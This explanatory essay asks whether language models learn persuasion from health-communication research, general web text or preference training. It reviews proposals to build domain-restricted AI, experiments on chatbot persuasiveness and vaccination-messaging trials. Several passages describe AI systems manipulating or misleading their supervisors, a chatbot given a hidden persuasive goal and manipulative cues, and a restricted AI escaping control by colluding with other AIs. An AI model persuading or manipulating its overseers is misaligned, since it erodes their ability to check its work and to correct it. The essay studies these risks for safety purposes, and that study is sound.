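# Whether language models learn to persuade from scientific literature or from general text and feedback training

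## The claim about health-communication papers, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of text to predict how a passage continues. Companies turn these models into chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and people sometimes change their minds about politics, health or money after talking with them. This worries AI safety researchers because a system that can persuade its users or supervisors is harder to control and easier to misuse.

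One response is to build a domain-restricted AI, which would learn only chosen subjects. It would know a great deal of science but very little about people, because human psychology would not be among those subjects. The reasoning is that an AI that never learned what persuades people would be worse at persuading them.

Biomedical collections include health-communication research, which studies which messages change health beliefs and behavior. These papers seem to explain how to persuade people, the skill the designers want to leave out. Removing them is an obvious precaution, but it may not have any effect, because language models also learn from web pages, novels and advertisements, and developers then train them further on what people approve of. No published experiment appears to have removed persuasion research from a training corpus and then measured the effect on people, so any answer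 rests partly on inference.

### Where the idea comes from

*Thoughts on Human Models*, a post by Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an early case for keeping AI ignorant of people. It argues that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has a model of the people checking it. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and people inspect the design. If the AI has no model of its inspectors, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it has learned what inspectors approve of, the design may look good mainly for that reason. The post also argues that a good psychological model makes it easier to hide activity, exploit loopholes and mislead people, so a system that models humans accurately is only a small step, perhaps one bug, away from a system that manipulates them.

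Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even a set of abstract puzzles carries some information about the people who composed it. Their example of an AI unlikely to acquire models of humans is one that learns in a computer-generated virtual world rather than from human text and video. A language model does not meet that standard, whichever papers its developer removes, because people also wrote all the remaining papers, and wrote them to convince other people.

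Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, described a similar training plan called STEM AI. The developer trains a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and uses tools that inspect its internal workings to check that it reasons only about those subjects. Such a system might help with protein folding, but it could not help researchers align other AI systems with human aims, because that work requires thinking about humans.

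In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose "Scientist AI", a system intended to be safe because it has no goals of its own. It is meant to explain human behavior instead of imitating it, so it has to know a good deal about people. Despite the name, restricting an AI to certain domains is only a side suggestion in the paper. They suggest that a safe general system could generate training data for a narrow AI, in a field chosen so that the narrow AI lacks expert knowledge of persuasion and hacking. They expect that such an AI could not escape human control by itself, though it might still collude with other AIs that have the missing skills.

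The same paper lists four things superhuman persuasion might come from: greater knowledge, greater reasoning ability, stronger skills of psychological manipulation, and a willingness to ignore ethical boundaries. Deleting health-communication papers mainly affects the psychological skills. It has little effect on knowledge and reasoning ability, and a scientific AI needs a lot of both.

### Why the papers are in the corpus at all

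Medical researchers test ways of getting people to stop smoking, take their tablets and accept vaccines. They study framing (whether to describe a screening test by the lives it saves or by the deaths from skipping it), fear appeals, tailoring (adapting a message to its reader) and motivational interviewing (counseling that draws out the patient's own reasons to change).

Some of this work tests machines as persuaders. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes a chatbot that improved attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccination. It also describes an experiment in which people judged messages from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, more effective than messages by human authors at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

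### How developers train a language model

Training happens in stages, and the papers are part of the first and largest, pretraining. In this stage, the model goes through a huge corpus and predicts what comes next at each point. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true continuation more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may well produce another, because lists of questions are common on the web.

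The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer supplies example answers, and the model learns to imitate them. A chat-tuned model is a base model that has had only SFT on general conversations. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) chat-tuned open models of different sizes on the same 100,000 examples, so that differences in companies' own fine-tuning would not affect the comparison.

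Preference training then makes the answers people prefer more likely. In the usual version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge many answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model can also predict something other than approval, such as how far an answer will shift a listener's opinion. A developer can also use a reward model to pick among several candidate answers without changing the chatbot.

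Pretraining data filtering removes chosen documents or tokens (words and word fragments) before training begins. It changes what the base model learns from, but not the example answers and human judgments used in later training. A scientific AI that researchers can talk to would probably need some of that later training, so human approval would still influence it even if its corpus were filtered.

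### How experimenters measure persuasion

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, measured persuasion in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) by asking people to rate their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument of about 250 words. The score was the change in rating. As a check, other participants read arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings hardly changed.

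The method is cheap, but Anthropic warned that some people may have reported a larger change in order to seem persuadable. A check that uses indisputable facts cannot measure how much this happened with claims people were unsure about.

Randomized control groups give a cleaner measure. The experimenter assigns some people to a persuasive conversation and others to none, asks everyone for their agreement with the same statement on a scale from 0 to 100, and computes:

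attitude change = average final agreement in the persuaded group − average final agreement in the control group

Attitude change is the persuaded group's final score minus the control group's, so scores of 60 and 50 (invented figures) would give a change of 10 percentage points (pp). Hackenburg and colleagues measured this in 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o produced a change of 11.76 pp. In a follow-up one month after the first of their three experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

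Figures from studies of messages and studies of conversations are not directly comparable, because a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 percentage points further than a 200-word message that the same model wrote.

Agreement on a scale is still only self-reported. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) also recorded whether participants would sign a petition or give up part of a cash bonus. In the health task, they asked participants to spend bonus money on a trial of a fictitious food supplement. Some studies in the survey by Rogiers and colleagues used a weaker measure, asking people only how effective a message seemed, though a reader can admire a leaflet about smoking and still keep smoking.

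### Capability and propensity

All these measurements concern persuasive capability, which is how far a model can shift people's attitudes or behavior when it is set to do so. Propensity to persuade is a separate quantity that describes how often a model tries without being asked. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) argues for counting attempts separately from their success. An attempt that fails on one listener may work on another. The paper defines an attempt as content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds.

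Chatbots' measured propensity to persuade can be very high when persuasion is defined broadly. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday conversations with five chatbots, starting from questions on Reddit. One of the five, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled the persuasion techniques in each reply. The chatbots were not instructed to persuade, but 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 human replies on Reddit. The most common technique was the logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of the chatbots' replies, so giving someone a reason was enough to count. Because the users were also simulated, the study cannot show whether any of these replies would have changed a real person's mind.

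More attempts do not necessarily mean more effect. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations with real people. In one condition they told it to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another they gave no such instruction and told it not to deceive. In the public-policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a cue in the first case and 8.8% in the second. Both versions moved people more than static information cards did, and the experimenters found no significant difference between the two. The results for finance and health were less tidy, and on some measures there the explicit instruction did help. (Even the 8.8% overstates unprompted propensity, since the model had a persuasive goal in both conditions.)

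The proposal to filter out health papers should be judged by its effect on capability, because it is meant to leave the system bad at manipulating people even if something prompts it to try. If a developer made a chatbot decline to argue but left its ability intact, the chatbot would still pass a test that measured only propensity.

### Three explanations of the ability

According to the research hypothesis, models learn to persuade from studies of persuasion. One reason to take this seriously is that these studies report how messages affected people, which most persuasive writing does not. A sales page, for example, doesn't include the number of readers who closed it. A health-communication paper describes two versions of a message, the people who received them, and the difference in what those people then believed or did. If models rely on that kind of information, removing the papers from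 the training data should make them measurably less persuasive, especially on health topics.

Under the general-text hypothesis, a model learns to persuade from everything else in the corpus. People argue, advertise, flatter, apologize and negotiate all over the web, and characters do the same in fiction. A model that predicts such text well has to predict what a person would say to win someone over. General text also supplies facts, and in experiments so far, a chatbot's persuasiveness has been more closely related to the number of checkable claims it makes than to its use of psychological technique. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained without the papers should persuade about as well as one trained with them.

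The feedback hypothesis is that models learn to persuade through preference training. People tend to approve of answers that convince them, so a model rewarded for approval may get better at convincing, even if no document in its training data explained how. Filtering the corpus would then leave the cause in place, and changing what raters reward would matter more. Bengio and colleagues write that an AI could learn persuasion from human behavior or that the skill could emerge from reinforcement learning.

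These explanations can all be partly true. Preference training can only reinforce answers that the model already gives at least occasionally, so it depends on what the model learned in pretraining. General text might supply the fluency and the arguments, health research might make them more effective in conversations about vaccines, and preference training might make a style the model can already use its default.

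### Two meanings of "comes from"

The question is also ambiguous. Saying that an ability comes from a source may mean that the source alone could teach it, or that the ability shrinks when the source is removed. The answers to these two questions can differ greatly when sources overlap. The figures below are invented to show this and do not describe a real model.

| Persuasion-relevant text in the corpus | Attitude change (invented) |
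|---|---|
| None | 0 pp |
| Health-communication papers alone | 2 pp |
| General text alone | 6 pp |
| Both | 6.1 pp |

Training on the papers alone makes the model 2 percentage points more persuasive, a third of the gain from general text alone. Yet removing the papers from the full corpus reduces the gain by only 0.1 points, from 6.1 to 6, because the model learns nearly all of the same skill from general text. So this model can learn persuasion from the papers, even though deleting them would be pointless.

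A loss that small would also be very hard to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues pooled several unusually large experiments and estimated the benefit of giving a chatbot information about its listener at 0.43 pp (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64 pp).

The papers and general text could also complement each other rather than overlap. Suppose that the papers alone give 0 pp, because a model trained on so little text can barely write a sentence, that general text alone gives 4 pp, and that both together give 6 pp (again invented). Removing the papers would then lower the effect by 2 pp. An experiment that trained a model only on the papers would, in this case, underestimate the effect of removing them.

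The answer also depends on what else the developer leaves out. In the table, if the developer has already excluded general text, deleting the papers takes the model from 2 pp to zero, so the precaution could matter a good deal for a strict scientific AI. For a "scientific" AI that starts from an ordinary base model and only gets extra training on journals, the same deletion makes a difference of 0.1 pp, because the base model was already trained on web text.

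## What measured persuasion by chatbots consists of

Health-communication papers can make a chatbot more persuasive only if the techniques they describe work when a chatbot uses them. Researchers have tested some of these techniques by instructing chatbots to persuade in different ways and comparing the effects. So far, telling a chatbot to present facts has worked better than telling it to use psychological techniques, though most of the evidence comes from political topics.

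### Eight persuasion strategies

The largest comparison comes from three UK experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments involved 42,357 different people, or 76,977 participants if people who returned for another experiment are counted again. The 19 models ranged from open ones small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3.

Each participant received a randomly chosen political issue from an area such as housing, immigration or healthcare. They rated their agreement with three statements about it and wrote why they held their view. Those outside the control group then had a text conversation of two to ten turns with a chatbot that argued for one side.

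The experimenters also gave the chatbot one of eight instructions at random. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and the information instruction told it to present lots of facts and evidence. The other six were:

- deep canvassing: ask about the person's views and listen before arguing
- storytelling: share personal experiences and build a narrative
- norms: show that other people, especially similar people, agree
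- moral reframing: connect the position to the listener's own moral values
- debate: use rhetorical elements found in UK parliamentary debates
- free choice: read descriptions of all the strategies above and use any or none

Political scientists have tested deep canvassing and moral reframing in field experiments, so these instructions work like a very short manual of influence.

The information instruction was the most effective, changing attitudes by 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 pp for the basic instruction. Free choice beat the basic instruction by 1.37 pp and debate by 1.26 pp, while norms and storytelling made almost no difference. Moral reframing did 0.78 pp worse than the basic instruction, and deep canvassing 1.53 pp worse.

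Those figures average over all the experiments. The third experiment used only commercial models, and the differences there were larger:

| Instruction | Checkable claims per conversation | Attitude change compared with basic |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +2.8 pp |
| Free choice | 12.4 | +1.9 pp |
| Debate | 12.8 | +1.2 pp |
| Basic | 4.3 | 0 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.8 pp (not significant) |
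| Norms | 12.0 | −0.9 pp |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.8 pp |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.5 pp |

This doesn't mean deep canvassing is a bad technique. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be at a disadvantage with it, for example if people find them less empathic than a human canvasser. A chatbot that spends its first turns asking questions may also have too few left to argue.

A bigger problem with using these results to judge the value of persuasion research as training data is that all the models had already been through ordinary pretraining, probably on some of that research. The experiment measured the benefit of telling a model to use a technique. A model trained without any text about the technique might have done worse under every instruction, including the basic one.

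### Knowing the listener

Hackenburg and colleagues found that adapting messages to the reader, a technique that a good manual of influence would presumably explain, made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. They tested three methods: putting the participant's initial rating and written reasons into the chatbot's instructions; fine-tuning models on conversations that came with personal details such as age, education and party; and using a reward model with access to the same details to choose among possible replies. Personalization added an average of 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no single method added more than 1 point.

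So knowing someone's profile in advance helps only a little. But the chatbots without a profile could still respond to whatever the person told them. The experiment therefore shows little about how persuasive a chatbot would be if it could not adapt to its listener at all.

### Information density

The information instruction also produced the most claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract every fact-checkable claim from about 91,000 conversations, for a total of 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (r = 0.87).

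Information density is the number of such claims in a conversation. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more attitude change, with a correlation of 0.77. This estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99) because it comes from only eight instructions. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more attitude change.

Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the combinations of model, training method, instruction and personalization that the researchers tested. Among models with their developers' own fine-tuning, it explained 75%.

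These results do not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. The experimenters randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims. An instruction to present evidence may also make replies longer, more confident or more relevant, and any of those changes could be what persuades people.

The results for the norms instruction are a good reason for caution about predicting persuasion from the number of claims. In the third experiment, this instruction produced 7.6 more claims per conversation than the basic instruction, but its effect was 0.9 pp smaller. At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims should have added about 2.3 pp. Perhaps the kind of claim also matters, and a claim that most people support a policy is less convincing than one about what the policy would do.

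Participants' ratings of how much they had learned correlated even more strongly with attitude change, at 0.90. This is weaker support than it looks, because people who have just changed their minds will probably also report having learned something.

### More claims, more of them false

Most of the claims were accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each one from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50. But accuracy fell when the chatbots were instructed to supply more information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction and 78% under the others.

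Hackenburg and colleagues also picked the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, based on the model, instruction and other settings. These conversations changed attitudes by 15.9 percentage points. They contained 22.5 claims on average, compared with 5.6 across all conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

The chatbots' false claims seem to be a side effect of producing so many claims, rather than the reason they were persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Llama 3.1 405B was also no more persuasive when told to make information up than when given the ordinary information instruction, although this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

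### Chatbots against expert humans

People type slowly, so if information density matters, a chatbot should have a large advantage over a human persuader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The first three experiments covered ten UK policy questions. Participants talked by text to a person or a chatbot, without being told which, while the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The chatbots, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the information strategy from the earlier research.

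All the human persuaders except the randomly recruited online workers could win prizes of up to £1,000. The selected online workers were chosen through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the policy positions and had about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

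| Human persuaders | Their attitude change | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Selected online workers | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

One argument for removing health-communication papers is that they report which messages worked. Eight hours of coaching gave 43 of the debaters that kind of information about their own conversations. They could see how much each one had changed the other person's attitude, read the chatbot's instructions, practice against it, and look up what it would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 pp, which was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5 pp). A language model may learn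 more from such data than a person does in eight hours, but the result suggests that feedback on what worked is not enough to make a good persuader much better.

Limiting the chatbots to roughly human speed and length had a much clearer effect. They normally replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters in the first experiment took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the condition with these limits, the chatbots' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp to 0.0 pp (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6 pp), and the average number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

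The changes in participants' ratings fit the information explanation. Their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points. Their ratings of how well the partner understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was fell about half as much. Participants also found the slower chatbot more human.

This is better evidence than the earlier correlation because the experimenters assigned the limit at random. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the claims, since the limit also changed the length and timing of the messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the number of claims and the number of words in the same statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with attitude change. They say they cannot tell why. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces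 a given person, or people might take many arguments as a sign of a strong case.

If 1.6 extra claims was a 54% increase, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The slowed-down chatbots made more than twice as many but were no more persuasive. Either extra claims bring diminishing returns or the debaters used each one more effectively, perhaps through skills that counting claims doesn't measure.

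In the fourth experiment, participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6 and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the share of the bonus donated by 6.6 percentage points, and the chatbot raised it by 21.3 points. The chatbot's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion mechanisms in the questionnaire, including how far it got them to make a plan and to commit themselves step by step. These ratings may just reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, but the chatbot may also have used psychological techniques without being instructed to.

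Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants in the attitude experiments again five to ten months later. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They found no lasting difference in donations either.

### Taking the facts away

A more direct test is to forbid the chatbot to use facts. The best examples come from research on conspiracy theories. Many psychologists expected contrary evidence to have little effect on belief in these theories, because they thought people hold such beliefs to meet psychological needs.

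In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to each person's beliefs. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

That result alone doesn't show that the evidence was responsible, because the chatbot was also polite, attentive and trying to persuade. An experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026) tested some of these factors separately. In one version, the chatbot could give relevant facts and counterarguments but wasn't instructed to persuade. Belief still fell by 11.6 points, a difference of 0.55 points from the ordinary persuasive version (95% interval −3.73 to 4.88). In another version, the chatbot kept its replies as short as it could, which roughly halved their length but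 very probably preserved at least half of the original effect.

The only version that failed was the one in which the chatbot had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterargument. An earlier preprint of *Just the facts*, which describes eight versions tested on 1,297 people, reports that this version had no effect on belief. Changing conspiracy beliefs therefore seems to require facts and reasons but not an intention to persuade.

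The experiment cannot separate the effects of facts and reasoning, because the chatbot had to do without both. Gordon Pennycook, one of the researchers on the 2024 study, told MIT Sloan that evidence matters more than they had thought, provided that it relates to what people believe. To find relevant evidence, a chatbot has to understand the person's objection. This is a modest kind of knowledge about people, and the chatbot can get it from what the person has just written, without a theory of persuasion.

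### How far this applies to health

Conspiracy theories are claims about what happened, so evidence can directly support or refute them. Evidence often bears less directly on health decisions. A smoker may accept every fact about lung cancer and still smoke, and research on fear appeals and motivational interviewing exists largely because of such people.

The political experiments covered healthcare only as a policy question. Someone's opinion on hospital funding is a poor guide to whether a chatbot could get them to take their medication. Akbulut and colleagues found that instructing their chatbot to manipulate people helped it on some health and finance measures, so technique may matter more for health than the political results suggest.

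Techniques other than presenting facts may matter more for changing behavior than for changing opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which a chatbot's effect on attitudes could be unrelated to its effect on actions, and information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. For this reason, the chatbot in the donation experiment was instructed to talk about the impact of a gift instead of simply presenting as many facts as possible.

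The findings are also limited because the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation and were reading text from a stranger. Outside a study, many people would stop reading long before the twentieth claim. Rapport could also matter more in speech or in person, or when the persuader is someone the listener already trusts, such as their doctor.

People who supervise a scientific AI would also differ from these participants in knowing a lot about the subject. In the 2026 experiments, the chatbots' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 pp among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 pp among those who knew less. Knowledge therefore gave some protection, but not much. None of the participants was an expert checking an AI's work in their own field, so the results are only weak evidence of how such a person would react.

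### A store of evidence and a manual of influence

Scientific papers could help a chatbot persuade people in two ways. Some supply facts it could cite, such as a trial showing that a vaccine prevents hospital admissions. Others could teach it how to change minds, such as a trial showing that one reminder letter led to more vaccinations than another. The proposal to remove health-communication papers is aimed at the second kind.

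The experiments suggest that a chatbot's store of information matters more than its persuasive technique, at least for changing people's opinions. Chatbots were most persuasive when they presented a lot of information. They lost their lead over coached debaters when they had to write short, slow messages, and they failed to change conspiracy beliefs when they could not use evidence or argument. Direct instructions to use techniques from the persuasion literature mostly added little or made the chatbots less persuasive.

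If this is right, a scientific AI trained without persuasion research would keep the more useful part of its ability to persuade. It would still be trained on the vaccine trials and could cite twenty of them in a conversation. A developer can't filter out that ability without also removing the science, which is the reason for building the system.

This is an inference, since every chatbot in these experiments had probably trained on both kinds of paper. Knowledge from the manual might help a model choose which facts to mention, and counting its claims would not detect this. A model that had the facts but no information about what people worry about might cite twenty irrelevant trials.

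The AI could also draw only on what it had read. A system trained only on science would have plenty to say about vaccines but much less about rents or immigration, so its persuasiveness might vary a lot between topics. It would probably be less persuasive on political questions than the political results suggest, because those results come from models trained on the whole web.

Even so, a gap in a model's knowledge may not be much of a safeguard, because a chatbot can invent claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with attitude change. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up also had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. A model that can write plausible claims might therefore persuade people on subjects it knows little about,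 at least if they know little about them too.

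## What health-communication papers contain and how much it helps a persuader

Health-communication papers contain general findings about how to word a message, the results of the trials behind those findings, and often the messages tested. Most of the findings are small advantages that appear in one trial but not the next. Someone who knew them all would probably persuade only slightly better than someone who sent a clear message with good evidence. The best reason to think the papers matter is that they record what people did after receiving a message, which even experts often guess wrong.

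### General findings and exact wording

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled experiments on 30 choices that the writer of a message can make. Their review covers four of the best-known topics in the field:

- Gain and loss framing: in 165 studies, describing the benefits of acting worked about as well as describing the costs of not acting.
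- Fear appeals: a stronger threat was slightly more persuasive on average. Showing readers that they could do what the message asked had about twice the effect.
- Tailoring: messages adapted to a cultural group did slightly better than messages without the adaptation.
- Narrative: stories did slightly better than messages without a story.

Two other topics concern counseling and whole programs more than single messages. In motivational interviewing, counselors ask open questions and reflect the answers back. Researchers classify each remark in recorded sessions to see what a counselor said just before a patient began to argue for change. The taxonomy of behavior-change techniques, which Susan Michie and colleagues published in 2013, is a standard list of 93 techniques, such as setting goals and monitoring one's own behavior. Researchers use it to describe what a program contained, but it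 doesn't rank the techniques by how well they work.

A model could learn a general rule from these papers, such as "tell people that they are able to do it", and apply it to new topics. It could also imitate wording, because many papers print the messages or scripts that researchers used. *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2024) prints all 14 text messages from trials promoting COVID-19 boosters, including several that urged patients to "claim your dose today". It also reports how much each message raised vaccination, so a model could copy the best one without any theory of why it worked.

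General rules are easy to restate, so textbooks, news articles and marketing blogs repeat them. Exact scripts and their results are probably harder to find outside the papers. So if removing the papers from a model's training data has an effect, it may come more from losing the scripts than the rules.

### Small advantages that vary between trials

O'Keefe and Hoeken's review covers 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. Each study compared two versions of a message, and the reviewers expressed the difference as a correlation, r, which is 0 if the versions are equally persuasive. The median across the 30 choices was 0.10. With an effect of that size, if you picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the better version would be the more persuaded of the two about 56% of the time. (This conversion assumes that readers' responses follow a bell curve.)

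An average can also hide large differences between studies. To show these, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a 95% prediction interval for each choice, which is the range where the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall:

prediction interval = M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here M is the average effect, SE is its standard error, τ² is the variance of the true effects across studies, and t is a multiplier of about 2. A confidence interval for the average leaves out τ². More studies can make SE very small and the estimate of the average precise, but if the technique really works better in some settings than others, τ² stays large and the next result is still hard to predict.

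The last column of this table is a rough calculation from the other two. It assumes that the true effects also follow a bell curve.

| Choice that is better on average | Average r | 95% prediction interval | Chance that it is the worse choice next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain framing over loss framing | 0.016 | −0.149 to 0.180 | 42% |
| Story over no story | 0.067 | −0.107 to 0.237 | 22% |
| Cultural tailoring over none | 0.073 | −0.223 to 0.357 | 31% |
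| Strong threat over weak threat | 0.100 | −0.396 to 0.551 | 35% |
| Showing readers that they can act | 0.199 | −0.138 to 0.495 | 11% |
| More evidence over less | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 | 1% |

A writer who follows the research and uses a stronger threat would make the message worse about a third of the time. For 28 of the 30 message choices, the prediction interval included both positive and negative effects.

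One of the two exceptions was including more evidence, which fits the finding that chatbots persuade better when they make more checkable claims. A user can therefore give a chatbot the most dependable advice in this literature in one sentence. The other exception was a sales technique called disrupt-then-reframe, in which the persuader says something briefly confusing and then offers a reason to agree. It had the largest average effect, 0.287, but this is based on only 14 studies with 1,106 participants. Reminding people that they are free to refuse was nearly a third exception (0.175, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.346).

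O'Keefe and Hoeken found that knowing when to use each technique would give an expert little further advantage. They repeated the analysis for particular audiences and kinds of message, and then for pairs of such conditions. The median effect was 0.07 with one condition specified and 0.06 with two, and nearly all the prediction intervals still included zero. Even with the most favorable single condition for each choice, the advantage typically grew by only 0.06. In print, for example, stories had an average advantage of 0.055, but the prediction interval extended down to −0.127.

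These conditions were broad ones, such as the audience's sex or the style of humor. A model that had read every trial might find finer patterns than the reviewers could test, though many of them would be flukes. The true effects may also be smaller than the averages, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results.

The review measures how much two messages differ in effect, a limitation that matters more for a domain-restricted system. As O'Keefe and Hoeken stress, two very effective messages can differ very little. Both messages in each pair were written by people who already knew how to talk to others. The review therefore shows that persuasion research adds little to ordinary social knowledge, but not how much it would add for an AI without that knowledge.

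### Results in vaccination campaigns

Many of the studies in such reviews measured attitudes or intentions. Vaccination records are better evidence, and several recent trials have used them. Some of these trials are megastudies, which test many treatments at once on one large group of people.

*A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes a megastudy of nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients in the United States. Teams of behavioral scientists designed 22 sets of text messages encouraging people to get a flu shot. Every set raised vaccination rates compared with sending no message, by 2.0 percentage points on average. The most successful set told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you", and sets with several messages did better than those with one.

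Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, found that reminders raised COVID-19 booster uptake by 1.05 percentage points within 30 days. Adding free rides didn't raise it further, even though they sound like more practical help than a text message.

Saccardo and colleagues ran three trials at once with 314,824 patients of a Los Angeles health system. Without a message, 12.4% of patients got a booster within four weeks. Reminders raised this by 1.13 percentage points on average, or about 11 more vaccinations per 1,000 patients. The best-supported wording, "claim your dose," raised it by 0.78 points more than other messages that also linked to a place to book, or about 8 more vaccinations per 1,000.

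Adding a doctor's recommendation to messages that already had the "claim your dose" wording raised uptake by only 0.09 points, which was not statistically significant. The recommendation had worked when sent alone, so the two techniques seem to be substitutes. This is a reason to doubt that an expert could write a very persuasive message by combining many techniques that each have a small effect.

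Results from other countries vary. In the trial reported in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, three kinds of persuasive message together may have raised people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.8 points, but none raised vaccination itself by a statistically significant amount. App notifications did better in *A national nudge study of differently framed messages*, a trial in Saudi Arabia where four of the five message types led to more booked appointments than in the control group. The best type, which used social norms, had a 21.0% booking rate. However, in the message groups, the researchers counted only people who received the notification, and people with a working, up-to-date app may already have been keener to get vaccinated.

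An extra 8 vaccinations per 1,000 patients is useful to a health service that can send a million texts, and a similar gain would be useful to someone spreading misinformation to a million people. An effect that small would be of little use to an AI trying to persuade one supervisor.

### What people get wrong without trials

The same booster trials also provide the strongest evidence that the literature can help a persuader. One trial tested messages that suggested getting a flu shot and a booster in a single visit. When Saccardo and colleagues asked which of three messages would work best, 60% of 40 people at behavioral science conferences and 70% of 498 members of the public chose the one that presented the two vaccines as a bundle. In the trial, that message was the only one of the 14 that didn't do significantly better than sending no message.

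Similarly, in an online experiment with 1,774 people, messages that corrected misconceptions about boosters or praised patients for their earlier vaccinations raised the intention to get a booster by about 0.4 on a seven-point scale. But among the patients who received them as texts, the messages did no better than a simple reminder.

Ordinary text mostly reflects what people find convincing, so a language model that had learned only from such text, or from human ratings of messages, would probably favor the bundle too. The trial report corrects this mistake, as does, to some extent, any paper reporting that a plausible idea failed.

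The bundled message raised vaccination by an estimated 0.27 points and the best message raised it by 1.93, so following the trial instead of popular opinion would add 1.66 points. That is probably an overestimate, because the top result in a trial usually reflects chance as well as the message's effectiveness, and Duckworth and Milkman recommend adjusting it downward to account for this. "Claim your" is also a stock phrase in advertising, so a model could learn the wording there, even if it didn't learn how well the wording had done in a trial.

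The clearest evidence on whether this knowledge would help a chatbot in conversation would come from trials that gave two health chatbots the same medical facts and only one of them guidance from behavior-change research. Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) provide an indirect test in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, where they tried to predict which of two replies to the same post on a Reddit debate forum had changed someone's mind.

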